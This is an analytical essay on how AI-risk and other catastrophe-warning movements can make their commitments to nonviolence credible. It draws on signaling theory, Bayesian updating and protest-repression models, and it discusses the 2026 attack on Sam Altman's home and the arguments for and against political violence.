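# How movements that warn of catastrophe can make commitments to nonviolence credible

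## What a commitment to nonviolence is and why it is doubted

A risk-focused movement mainly claims that some technology or practice threatens a catastrophe. The best-known examples are the campaigns against nuclear weapons. Others include parts of the environmental movement and several small groups that have campaigned in recent years to pause or ban the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which they believe could kill everyone. Many such groups make a commitment to nonviolence, which is a public promise not to use or support violence, along with any rules and penalties that back it. The promise is credible if people have good reason to believe it, because the group has both the motive and the means to keep it.

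In April 2026, people openly doubted one of these promises after someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man who had written of humanity's "impending extinction" by AI, according to the federal complaint described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The accused had posted on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that wants a halt to advanced AI development. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also warns about AI, had condemned the attack on the day it happened, in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

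In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the technology investor Garry Tan was unpersuaded by the movement's disavowals and called the attack the predictable endpoint of an ideology. As evidence he cited an exchange between a journalist and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that superhuman AI would end human life, and commented that Yudkowsky's "restraint is strategic, not moral." The journalist had asked why, if the danger is so great, Yudkowsky was not attacking data centres himself. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether the journalist, on reading that he had done so, would conclude that AI had been stopped and everyone was safe. If not, he said, the journalist already knew that attacking them would not work.

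Other observers find the restraint puzzling. Brandon Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, saw a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures while reporting on a 22-year-old in the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic, another AI company. Some people therefore doubt that a risk-focused movement believes its own warning, because its conduct is mild, while others doubt that the conduct will stay mild, given the warning.

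### Principled and strategic nonviolence

Tan's remark depends on an old distinction between principled and strategic nonviolence. People who practise principled nonviolence refuse violence because they believe it is wrong. Those who practise strategic nonviolence, also called pragmatic, refuse it because they believe it does not work, or works less well than the alternatives. People usually associate the principled kind with Mohandas Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Game Theory & Nonviolent Resistance* describes a version of it in which activists must also turn their ill will towards the opponent into goodwill.

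The strategic school owes most to Gene Sharp, an American scholar who from the 1960s onward catalogued nonviolent methods and studied how they succeed. Karuna Mantena (2023), in *Competing Theories of Nonviolent Politics*, lists his reasons for leaving the moral argument aside. Most people in nonviolent movements had been neither pacifists nor absolute opponents of violence, so a theory built on pacifism misdescribed them. Activists in a struggle would learn more from past campaigns than from abstract debate. A record of success would also persuade sceptics whom moral argument could not. Sharp thought that believers and nonbelievers could work together, and he suggested, in a passage quoted in Peace Magazine's *Principled and Pragmatic Peace*, that the nonbelievers might often be the better planners.

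This breadth becomes a problem when people doubt the promise. A purely strategic group stays nonviolent as long as what it expects to achieve by nonviolent means (*N*) is at least as large as what it expects to achieve by force (*F*), each after subtracting expected losses. A purely principled group never makes the comparison, because force is not among its options. Anyone who relies on the strategic group's promise has to forecast its future estimates of *N* and *F*, which may change when a legislature rejects the group's bill or when members come to think that little time is left.

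Some strategic reasons for nonviolence are easier to abandon than others. Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area group that favours civil disobedience, argues on its website that history shows nonviolent movements can reach their goals quickly if enough people cooperate, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). A frustrated member can accept this general claim and still believe that his own case is an exception. It is harder to claim an exception to Yudkowsky's argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that a halt to AI development is useless unless it holds in every country, and that removing one executive, researcher or company would change nothing because others would carry on the same work. Greater desperation does not change either premise. But both premises are about how an industry is organised, so a sceptic can ask what Yudkowsky would do if the facts were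 different.

Still, Tan's inference goes further than his evidence. A person who gives a strategic reason may also hold a moral one, and the strategic reason is the better one to give a questioner who suspects that only morality keeps believers from violence. Yudkowsky also makes an argument in his essay that has little to do with effectiveness. He writes that lawful force is meant to be predictable, so that people can avoid it by obeying known rules, while private violence is neither predictable nor avoidable, and people are right to fear it. He does want states to enforce an AI treaty, if necessary by an airstrike on a data centre that defies it, which a pacifist would also reject. A group in his position renounces only unlawful force, and it does well to say so, because critics like Tan cite the airstrike proposal as proof that the renunciation is hollow.

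Mantena thinks the distinction between principled and pragmatic nonviolence is misleading. On her account, Gandhi and King practised self-discipline and accepted suffering partly because they thought this would move opponents and onlookers, so their ethical practice was part of their strategy. This matters for credibility because outsiders cannot observe activists' convictions, but they can watch how activists behave when the police drag them away. Principle does not guarantee nonviolence, because people lose convictions, and some who think violence is wrong make exceptions for defending the innocent, which is how a believer in imminent catastrophe might describe an attack. But principle does give people a reason to refrain when force looks useful. Groups benefit from saying plainly whether their reasons are principled or pragmatic because, as *Dilemmas in promoting nonviolence* points out,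 many critics wrongly assume that pragmatic activists hold pacifist views.

### Whether damage to property is violence

A promise to avoid violence is only as clear as the word "violence", and the hardest disagreement is about whether damaging property counts. In *Violence*, the historian Howard Zinn recounts a 1985 trial in Missouri, held after protesters entered a nuclear missile silo and did minor damage to the concrete, a hatch handle and some equipment. The judge told one of them, Martin Holladay, that he did not accept Holladay's definition of nonviolence, because violence includes injury to property. Holladay responded by asking whether the weapon belonged in the same category as other things people own.

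The judge was applying the broad definition of violence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* attributes to the authorities, much of the public and many scholars. The encyclopedia traces it to two ideas found in John Locke. One is that a person's property is an extension of the person, and the other is that someone willing to destroy your belongings may be willing to hurt you next. There is also a practical worry that sabotage can injure people the saboteur never meant to harm.

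On the narrow definition, violence is harm to people. Its defenders object that the broad definition groups a man who burns his own draft card in protest with a man who burns a cross to terrorise his neighbours, because both destroy an object. Some philosophers hold that a protest can remain nonviolent if the damage is minor and closely tied to the message, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cone of a warhead. Sharp and the philosopher Candice Delmas prefer to treat property damage as neither violent nor nonviolent and to judge each case separately. A related dispute is whether "terrorism" should include ecotage, the sabotage of objects that activists hold responsible for environmental destruction. In *Eco-terrorism or Justified Resistance?*, Steve Vanderheiden argues that it should not, but that ecotage still needs moral limits.

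The narrow definition has good philosophical arguments behind it, but it is a weaker basis for a promise. A pledge that permits arson will not reassure a company or police force that counts arson as violence, however carefully the group has defined its terms. Some organisers therefore ask participants to follow the broad definition. *Questions for the Movement*, an essay on property damage in nonviolent action, describes protests where people personally commit not to damage property. But a group that adopts this rule gives up symbolic acts like Holladay's, and a single broken window breaks its pledge.

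The following scale runs from the acts that almost everybody accepts to those that a commitment to nonviolence always excludes.

| Kind of act | Examples | Legal position | Is it violence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful protest | Petitions, authorised marches, boycotts | Legal | No |
| Civil disobedience | Sit-ins and blockades by people who usually accept arrest | Illegal, done openly | No, on the usual definition |
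| Property damage | Hammering on a warhead, sabotaging machinery | Illegal, done openly or in secret | Disputed |
| Attacks on people | Assault, threats of injury | Illegal | Yes |

Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent lawbreaking whose participants usually accept arrest. On the standard account, which the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher John Rawls, they act publicly and from conscience to change a law or policy, and accept the penalty to show that they respect the rule of law. Openness therefore matters nearly as much as the act itself. If two people do identical damage to a fence and one runs away while the other waits for the police, only the one who waits has given the public evidence that she respects the law.

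The scale sorts acts by kind, not by how much harm they do. A lawful strike by ambulance workers can lead to more deaths than smashing a window. Hunger strikes are hard to place on the scale because only the protester is at risk, yet Gandhi considered some of them coercive and even violent. He approved of fasts aimed at moral persuasion. Groups also set their limits at different points on the scale. PauseAI US makes its volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law, according to a statement reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Stop AI accepts arrest as part of its method. Both groups renounce violence, but an outsider who sees Stop AI break one law on principle may wonder what other laws it would break.

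### Four audiences

A movement's members, the public, the state and the company it opposes all hear the same promise of nonviolence, but they fear different things and have different evidence for judging it.

Members see the most, because they hear what people say in private meetings and know whether leaders rebuke talk of violence or laugh it off. They may fear that the group will drift into acts that could send them to prison, or that by refusing force it is failing the people it means to save. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that in late 2025 a founder of Stop AI gave up the group's commitment to nonviolence, assaulted another member and left the group worried that he might obtain a weapon. Those are allegations, but the members' alarm shows that they are likely to be the first to notice when someone in the group turns toward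 violence.

The public fears violence it can't foresee or avoid, and it sees little beyond news reports, public statements and the occasional blocked road, so it has trouble settling even simple facts. Tan wrote that the man accused of attacking Altman's home held six community roles in PauseAI. PauseAI said that he had no role in the organisation, had joined no campaign and had posted 34 messages in about two years, one of which drew a warning from moderators. On Discord, the chat service involved, a "role" can be just a label on an account, which may explain part of the contradiction, but a newspaper reader can't check. The public is also divided about violence. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that growing numbers of Americans tolerate violence against officials or corporations in support of their beliefs.

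Officials fear failing to prevent an attack. By October 2026, Riley McCabe was examining for a Washington research institute how new terrorist causes emerge and whether AI might become one (*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, 2026). Governments can investigate, search, prosecute and monitor what people write. Sledge and Biddle obtained a Philadelphia police document that shows officers scanning social media for posts against AI data centres (*Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, 2026). Such monitoring collects a great deal of lawful speech and poorly predicts who will act. People who know that the police are reading may also say less to the moderators and friends who could have calmed them down.

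A company that a movement opposes fears for its staff and its business. It sees the people outside its offices, the threats it receives and any warnings the movement passes on. When Stop AI lost track of its former founder, it notified the security teams of the major American AI developers, and a company can give that more weight than a press release. But a company also benefits when critics who want to shut down its main product look dangerous, so its disbelief is weak evidence that a promise of nonviolence is false. After the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the talk about AI was not responsible and had consequences. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* set his remark beside the industry's own history of alarming predictions.

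### Three questions about a promise

Doubts about a commitment to nonviolence come down to three questions, and a group can do well on one and badly on another.

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others will do, whether a group means its commitment to nonviolence is a question about its hidden character, or type. Here the type is either restrained or unrestrained. Both types can publish the same condemnation of violence, so the condemnation is cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice and that a liar could make just as easily. A costly signal is an act that conveys information because it demands more of one type than of the other. Signaling theory identifies when a sacrifice has that property.

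A movement that sincerely promises nonviolence may still abandon it later, when its leaders change, its campaigns fail or the deadline it believes in draws near. This risk is greatest when the commitment is strategic, meaning that the movement chose nonviolence because it seemed effective. The argument that extreme stakes could justify extreme acts adds to the risk, since it could give members a reason to break the promise.

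A group may commit to nonviolence but be unable to control its people. Nonviolent discipline is the degree to which participants stay nonviolent, even when provoked. Peter Ackerman and Hardy Merriman, trainers of activists whom the Heinrich Böll Foundation quotes, say it draws in more civilians and makes repression more likely to backfire. A group can strengthen discipline through in-group policing, which means punishing its own members for wrongs done to outsiders. Radical flanks and spoilers make discipline harder to maintain. A radical flank is the part of a movement that uses or endorses more extreme tactics than the rest, and a moderate group may have no authority over it. A spoiler uses violence to destroy trust between a moderate group and its opponent, and so has a reason to strike just when the two sides are beginning to talk.

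PauseAI's statement of April 2026 mostly addresses the question of control. It gives the number of messages, the warning and the ban, and concedes that the group "cannot predict or control the actions of every person who joins a public server". It also condemns violence, which a liar could do too, but its invitation to journalists and investigators to examine the group is better evidence of sincerity, because a liar would have more reason to avoid scrutiny. On whether the commitment will last, it says only that PauseAI will go on condemning violence. Stop AI has had to answer a different combination of doubts. Sharon Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that the group told the public it had removed two of its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence. Removing a founder is evidence that a group enforces its rules, but in this case someone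 who helped write the rules had reportedly stopped believing in them.

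## When a promise or a sacrifice carries information

The theory of costly signals began with hiring. An employer can't see in advance how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive. The economist Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how a diploma could reveal productivity even if studying did nothing to increase it. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education of level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting money, time and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold *t* and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold adds 1 to anyone's pay. Less productive applicants won't study that much if *t* is more than 1, and more productive applicants will if *t* is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts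 the applicants perfectly, and the employer finds that people with diplomas are in fact more productive.

The same reasoning applies to groups that promise nonviolence. Suppose some act would win a group trust worth *B*, perhaps in the form of a meeting with legislators, a lighter police presence or new members. A restrained group gains by performing the act if it costs less than *B*. An unrestrained group is better off without the trust if the act costs it more than *B*. When both conditions hold, only restrained groups perform the act, and it identifies them:

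cost to a restrained group < *B* < cost to an unrestrained group

A commitment's credibility depends on how much more a violent group would lose by making it than a restrained group would, and the restrained group may lose nothing. Yoder (2026) makes this point about states in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, arguing that a credible signal must be one that would harm a hypothetical dishonest sender, but it need not harm an honest one. A group whose members carry no weapons loses little by letting stewards search bags before a march.

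Demanding extra proof is wasteful. In Spence's example, raising the education threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no new information and makes productive applicants get more education. Police similarly learn little, and burden the group, when they keep adding conditions after it has passed a good test.

The audience also decides how large *B* is. Spence describes employers' beliefs as self-confirming, because they shape the behaviour that later seems to confirm them. If the police treat cooperative groups the same as others, *B* is zero and restrained groups have no reason to cooperate. The police then see no difference between the types and conclude that cooperation never revealed anything about a group.

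### How much an act should change a belief

Most real acts separate the types imperfectly, so an audience has to work out how far to change its mind. Bayes' rule gives the answer. If *r* is the share of restrained groups that perform an act and *u* is the share of unrestrained groups that do, then the probability that a group is restrained, once it has performed the act, is

prior × *r* / (prior × *r* + (1 − prior) × *u*)

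If 900 of 1,000 groups are restrained, a newspaper reader who knows nothing else about a particular group should put the probability that it is restrained at 0.90. If all 1,000 groups then publish a statement against violence, the reader learns nothing about which groups are restrained. The probability stays at 0.90 because 900 of the 1,000 groups that published the statement are restrained.

Some groups open their planning meetings to outsiders. Suppose 60% of 900 restrained groups and 20% of 100 unrestrained groups do this. Then 540 of the 560 groups with open meetings are restrained, so the probability that such a group is restrained rises from 0.90 to 0.96. Among the groups that keep their meetings closed, 360 are restrained and 80 are unrestrained, so the probability falls to 0.82. These groups lose some trust even if they have innocent reasons for keeping their meetings closed.

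Finally, suppose members make a long and dangerous sacrifice for the cause in 10% of restrained groups and 20% of unrestrained ones, or 90 and 20 groups. The probability that such a group is restrained falls from 0.90 to 0.82. The sacrifice makes the reader trust the group less, even though it hurts far more than an open meeting does. This is because only the ratio of *r* to *u* matters, and here it is one half.

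### Resolve and restraint

An unrestrained group might well be more likely to make such a sacrifice. People who risk their health for a cause evidently care about it a great deal, and so do most people who would use violence for it. Suffering signals resolve because half-hearted people are less willing to endure it. Spence noted that a signal can be informative about one ability and useless for another, because the difficulty of sending it may depend on the first but not the second. The hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices are good evidence that the strikers believe their own warning, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if the warning failed.

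A hunger striker may have chosen a method that endangers only herself when other methods were open to her. If this is true of most strikers, the 10% and 20% in the example should be swapped. But then the evidence of restraint comes from her choice of method, and the amount she suffers adds nothing to it.

Scholars of international relations keep the two kinds of signal apart. In coercive bargaining, a state tries to show that it will fight for what it wants. In reassurance, it tries to show that its aims are no danger to the other side. A movement often attempts both at once, telling a company that it will never give up and that nobody will get hurt. Yoder argues that reassurance is the harder task, for reasons that carry over fairly well:

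- A weak state may behave well only because it has no choice, so its good conduct is a poor guide to what it will do once it is strong. A small group with no money and a police car outside may be peaceful for the same reason.
- Friendly gestures can leave even an honest state exposed, so some honest states don't make them, and dishonest states are then harder to pick out.
- Observers can't always tell which issue a state's good behaviour concerns. A group that is peaceful at a routine demonstration might act differently on the day a company releases the system that the group most fears.

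*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes threats more believable and assurances less so. Powerful states therefore need a reputation for restraint. A movement that expects to grow has reason to build that reputation while it is still small, although its record from that period will count for less than its members might hope.

Violence can make a group's threats more credible while undermining its promises. In an abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Cognitive Biases About Violence as a Negotiating Tactic* (2013), the political scientist Max Abrahms observes that terrorism makes a threat more credible than milder tactics do. In theory this should help win concessions, but many studies have found that it doesn't. This is probably because a government wants to know that the attacks will stop if it gives in, and a group that has just shown it is willing to kill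 can't easily convince the government that they will.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

A group can make a promise more believable by giving something up in advance, or by arranging to face a penalty if it breaks its word. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called these methods sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it mobilises troops, because the money is spent whatever happens next. It ties its hands when it makes a public threat and its own citizens would punish it for backing down, a penalty known as an audience cost. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

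Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states in practice avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. This objection applies much less to a promise of nonviolence, which gives up only the option of violence. Leaders who insist on keeping that option confirm their audience's fears. They do have good reason to word the promise carefully, since a group that commits never to break any law also gives up sit-ins.

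Audience costs arise only if the audience would object to a broken promise. A leader who promises nonviolence in front of donors, churches and allied politicians has something to lose if they would all desert the group after an attack. If the only listeners are members who would cheer the attack, the leader can break the promise without losing support.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two kinds of cost to Fearon's list and tested all four on 1,707 American adults. Each participant read about a country that threatened war unless a rival left a disputed territory. The signal cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and participants rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat. The table's examples from movements are illustrations and were not part of the experiment.

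| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Possible example for a movement | Average rating at cost 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, with no refund | Training stewards for a march | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A contract to pay damages after any violence | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Installment | Over time, whatever it does | Monthly fees for an outside monitor | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
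| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | A deposit | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Of the four kinds of cost, only the refundable payment was more convincing than no cost at all when it was small. Costless threats were also more credible than theory predicts. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about one found it credible.

The results are suggestive at best for a movement, because the participants were judging threats of war rather than promises of peace. Comparisons between rows are also risky, because the wording must have had a considerable effect on the ratings. Even with nothing at stake, the average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on the description of the signal.

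### What movements can do to show restraint

Condemning violence is the easiest and most common device available to a movement. It adds little to a group's credibility, but silence can do severe damage. Suppose that after an attack, 99% of restrained groups and 90% of unrestrained ones condemn it. If the probability that a group is restrained starts at 0.90, a condemnation raises it to about 0.91, while a refusal to condemn lowers it to about 0.47. A group is therefore right to condemn an attack quickly, though critics are right not to be very impressed when it does.

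Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, discusses a finding by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that messages that require no sacrifice can be informative when they cover several issues, even where they would carry no information on a single one. The intuition is that a speaker who has to rank the issues can't exaggerate all of them. If a group announces that it will block the front gate all week but won't enter the building, it has admitted something the police don't want to hear, which gives them some reason to believe its promise to stay out.

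Any group, restrained or not, can easily publish a rule that members must renounce violence. Enforcing the rule is harder for an unrestrained group, which would have to expel people it wants to keep. Publishing the rule helps mainly because outsiders can then check whether the group expels anyone for breaking it.

Giving the police advance notice of a protest limits what a group can do afterwards. *Credible Commitments* (Slantchev, 2014) lists reducing one's own freedom of action as one way to make a promise credible, along with changing future payoffs and manipulating risk. A group that tells the police where and when it will gather makes it harder to launch a surprise attack there, but a restrained group gives up nothing it wanted to do. The police can also use the notice to close the site. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes repression after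 a protest begins from preventive repression, such as obstructing public spaces beforehand, and its model implies that preventive repression makes protest less predictable. Where police use notice to stop lawful protests, peaceful groups also have good reason not to give it, so the police can infer little from a group's silence.

This is a version of a wider dispute among scholars of international relations, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes. Some hold that harmless states can always find a sacrifice large enough to convince others and still safe enough to make. Others think that states have to assume the worst about each other. Whether a protest group can find such a sacrifice depends a good deal on the police, who can make it safer to give notice of a march by promising not to use the notice against the group if the march is peaceful.

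Willingness to spend a night in jail is mostly evidence of resolve, because jail is unpleasant for anybody. Accepting arrest is also evidence of restraint, because people who wait for the police give up their names and fingerprints, appear in court and may attract attention for years. These consequences are worse for someone planning a secret attack than for someone with nothing to hide. Some observers will still hold the lawbreaking itself against those who accept arrest.

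A bond is money that a group forfeits if it breaks its promise. Reiter mentions an early form of the idea, in which ancient Greek city-states exchanged oaths, and later hostages, to make their agreements more credible. If a neutral party holds a deposit and returns it after a year without violence, a restrained group loses only the use of the money for that year, while an unrestrained group expects to lose the whole sum. Quek's result for refundable payments gives some reason to think even a modest deposit would help.

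The terms are hard to write. If any violence by anyone at a protest triggers the forfeit, a spoiler or hostile infiltrator can bankrupt a peaceful group by throwing a single punch. If only violence ordered by the leaders counts, the group can keep its money by never putting orders in writing. Sensible terms would penalise the group for what it controls, such as failing to report a threat or expel an attacker.

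Outside monitors come closest to satisfying the separating condition, provided they have enough access to detect preparations for violence. A restrained group that admits them accepts some embarrassment, some loss of privacy and the risk that a monitor passes its plans to the company it opposes, while an unrestrained group risks having its violent plans exposed. That risk is small if the monitor only attends one open meeting by appointment, because the group can plan violence at another meeting. A monitor with regular access to members, message archives and complaints is much harder to fool, but also harder for an honest group to accept.

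### When the public cannot tell whom to believe

Governments send signals too, and the public interprets them together with the movement's. When police arrest activists, a bystander may wonder whether the government is silencing people who deserve a hearing or protecting the public from people who don't. The economists Shadmehr and Boleslavsky model this problem in *International Pressure, State Repression, and the Spread of Protest* (2022), and at greater length in an earlier draft, *Institutions, Repression and the Spread of Protest*.

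In the model, activists are good if their demands would benefit the public and bad if their demands would harm it. A good government prefers good reforms to the status quo, and the status quo to bad reforms. A bad government prefers the status quo to any reform. The government knows whether the activists are good or bad, and decides whether to concede or repress. If it represses, a bystander who doesn't know whether the activists or the government are good decides whether to join the protest. If he joins, the government falls and the activists get their reform.

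Let *p* be the public's initial probability that the government is bad, and *q* its probability that the activists are bad. Seeing repression raises both, to *p′* and *q′*, because it is more common when either side is bad. If a good reform is worth *g* to the bystander, a bad reform costs him *h*, and life under a bad government costs him *s*, he joins when

*g*(1 − *q′*) − *hq′* > −*sp′*

The left side is what he expects from the activists' reform, and the right side is what he expects if he stays at home. Shadmehr and Boleslavsky assume *h* is larger than *s*, so helping bad activists is a mistake even under a bad government.

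The outcome depends on how suspicious the public is of the activists to begin with. There are two cut-offs:

*q*₁ = (*s* + *g*)*p* / (*h* + *gp*) and *q*₂ = (*s* + *g*) / (*h* + *g*)

Below *q*₁, the bystander joins often enough that a bad government represses good activists only some of the time. Above *q*₂, the bystander never joins and a bad government always represses good activists. Between the cut-offs, either pattern or an intermediate one can last, because the government and the bystander each act on what they expect the other to do.

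Suppose, as an invented example, that *g* and *s* are 1, *h* is 2, and the public thinks the government is equally likely to be good or bad. The cut-offs are then 0.40 and about 0.67. If the public puts the chance that the activists are bad at 0.20, a bad government represses good activists one time in eight. At 0.30 it represses them about one time in five, and at 0.70 it always represses them.

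The activists in the model always protest and have no way to reveal their type. If they could, a signal that lowered *q* from 0.50 to 0.30 would be very valuable, because it would rule out the pattern in which the government represses good activists every time, but lowering *q* from 0.90 to 0.75 would change nothing, because the public would still stay at home. An attack by someone on the fringe could raise *q* and remove a peaceful movement's protection.

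A promise of nonviolence affects *q* only indirectly, because the types in the model are defined by what activists want, not how they behave. A completely peaceful group may still demand something harmful, and someone who thinks halting AI development would delay medical cures won't change their mind because the protesters were peaceful. The promise helps most when the public suspects activists of violence, and officials often encourage that suspicion. During the 2014 protests in Venezuela, for example, the information minister said the demonstrators were not students but violent gangs planning a civil war.

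Some accusations are partly true, which is why bystanders can't dismiss them all. Shadmehr and Boleslavsky recall that in 1975 the Shah of Iran blamed a protest by seminary students on religious reactionaries and communists. The students weren't communists, but some wanted a theocracy and did not say so openly. In Turkey in 2013, over 55% of respondents in a national survey agreed that the Gezi Park protests were a plot by foreign conspirators. Yet about half of the more than 4,400 protesters in another survey said they had joined after seeing the government's repression. The same police action made some people suspicious of the protesters and led others to join them.

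Weak protection for activists can backfire. If foreign governments sometimes stop a bad government from repressing good activists, the public has more reason to think that the activists who are repressed deserve it. People become less willing to join them, which leaves the bad government freer to try again. With the numbers above and *q* at 0.20, outside pressure reduces the repression of good activists only if it blocks more than seven attempts in eight. Courts that free some peaceful protesters could similarly damage the reputation of those still in jail.

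Shadmehr and Boleslavsky designed the model for authoritarian states, and they warn that parts of it fit democracies less well, since voters can remove a government whatever it does about a protest. But there is some evidence that restraint affects the police in democracies. In *Are Actions Costlier Than Words?*, Karavardanyan (2021) found that police are more likely to repress protests that use aggressive actions, and an additional analysis of American protests from 1960 to 1995 had a similar result. However, the police may be reacting to immediate danger rather than forming a view of a group's hidden character.

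### Divided audiences and imitation

Different audiences can interpret the same signal differently. Members may admire an arrest that a company's security staff see as a warning sign. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) criticises the assumption that the meaning of a costly signal is self-evident, because people tend to embrace information that fits their outlook and dismiss information that doesn't. In terms of Bayes' rule, two observers can disagree about *r* and *u* as well as about the prior. Someone who thinks extremists love publicity will expect unrestrained groups to invite journalists in, and will learn nothing when a group does.

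Rewarding a good signal can also make it unreliable. The separating condition requires *B* to be smaller than what an unrestrained group would lose by sending the signal. If giving notice to the police earns a group a slightly easier march, few violent people will bother to imitate it. If it earns them a tour of a company's offices, *B* may exceed what they lose by the deception, and they will give notice too. An audience that would be trusting a group with something dangerous should therefore ask for stronger evidence than one deciding whether to read a leaflet.

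A partial commitment may benefit an unrestrained actor. In Shadmehr and Boleslavsky's model, the bad faction of a government can bind itself to a limit on repression, for instance by giving judges some independence. The public then becomes less inclined to protest, and under some conditions the faction represses good activists more often than it could have without the limit. A movement could try something similar by adopting a strict code that covers its public marches but not its private activities. Outsiders should check what a pledge omits and whether the omitted activities are the dangerous ones.

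Penalties are also weaker when they fall in the future. Quek expects people to discount losses that a sender will suffer later, and the sender can discount them too. A forfeited deposit, a ruined reputation or ten years of police attention will deter an unrestrained group only if its members expect to live long enough to suffer the penalty.

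## Whether people who fear extinction have reason to keep the promise

Penalties mean little to people who expect to die soon, so a movement that predicts extinction needs other reasons to keep its promise. Many critics think it has none. Most people accept that you may use force against someone about to kill you if nothing else will stop him. People who believe that AI developers are about to kill everyone, and that no legislature will step in, seem to be in that position. They don't need to be certain, because about 8 billion people are alive, and an act that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. On this argument, a sincere believer should turn violent, and those who stay peaceful either doubt their own warning or haven't yet acted on it, so their promise is insincere or temporary.

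The critics can add that activists are not the only people with this fear. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

After the attack on Altman's home, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected social media posts that made the critics' argument in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. One writer called peaceful believers cowards. Another said that hurting Altman was either completely insane or totally sensible, and that believers had to pick one. Mowshowitz describes this as a trap in which believers who endorse violence are dangerous and those who reject it can be ignored. He is right that it is a trap, but the critics' argument still needs an answer.

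Opponents of abortion offer a rough comparison, since many of them think it kills children on a vast scale. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by a campaigner against AI risk, suggests that movements usually turn violent in response to violent repression rather than because of their beliefs, but concedes that people who bombed abortion clinics said they were preventing murder. Very few people with that belief have attacked anyone, so the critics are wrong to treat violence as the normal result of sincere belief, though they are right that a few believers may conclude that violence is justified.

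### Whether an attack would stop the technology

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky mainly replies that private violence could not bring about the worldwide halt he thinks is needed, because the industry can replace anyone it loses. He contrasts AI with causes where partial success is worth having. Blocking one coal-fired power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but in his view shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of people.

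Yudkowsky also points to the people who feared in 1945 that every country would acquire nuclear weapons and eventually use them. They built a coalition and then an international system to limit the spread of the weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of it despite their hostility. The campaigners did not prove their sincerity by attacking the owners of uranium mines, which would have left every government's reasons for wanting the bomb intact. Yudkowsky wants a similar treaty for AI, and he thinks violence would frighten the public and politicians whose support the treaty needs.

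Two formal models of AI races are relevant to this reply, although neither includes violence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner keeps the gains but everyone suffers if the technology goes wrong. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", rational competitors deploy early even though the expected result is negative. Competitors in that region would be unlikely to stop because someone had attacked one of them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) identifies conditions in which a leading state that fears catastrophe enough will pause out of self-interest. A treaty could plausibly change what states expect to gain from racing, but an isolated attack would change those expectations little.

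One of several objections in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay was that an attacker might hope to gain time. Yudkowsky can't dismiss delay as worthless, because he wants time for a treaty himself. But an attack could delay the treaty too, so it would gain time only if it set research back by more than it set back the treaty. If the industry can replace the target, the delay to research is close to zero. Nobody knows how long the delay to the treaty would be, but it could be long if legislators came to see the whole movement as a security threat.

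Another commenter argued that companies respond to incentives, so physical danger would make leading the race less attractive, and that the best researchers are hard to replace. Someone replied that attacks would probably weaken the safety teams inside companies and make an international agreement harder. Deterrence would also take a sustained campaign, and a group that tried one would have to fight governments that regard AI as a military priority, which is harder than persuading a legislature.

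Others pointed out that some violent movements have won, including the American revolutionaries, and that winners have reason to play down their own violence. This is a good reason not to say that violence never works. Yudkowsky's claim is narrower, since he limits the historical record he cites mainly to states with functioning police and bases his argument on how the AI industry is organised.

One commenter asked what should happen if governments refuse to act. If Yudkowsky is right about the industry, the promise should still hold, because an attack would be no more effective after a treaty had failed. Critics who call the promise temporary usually underrate this argument.

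### High stakes and mistaken judgements

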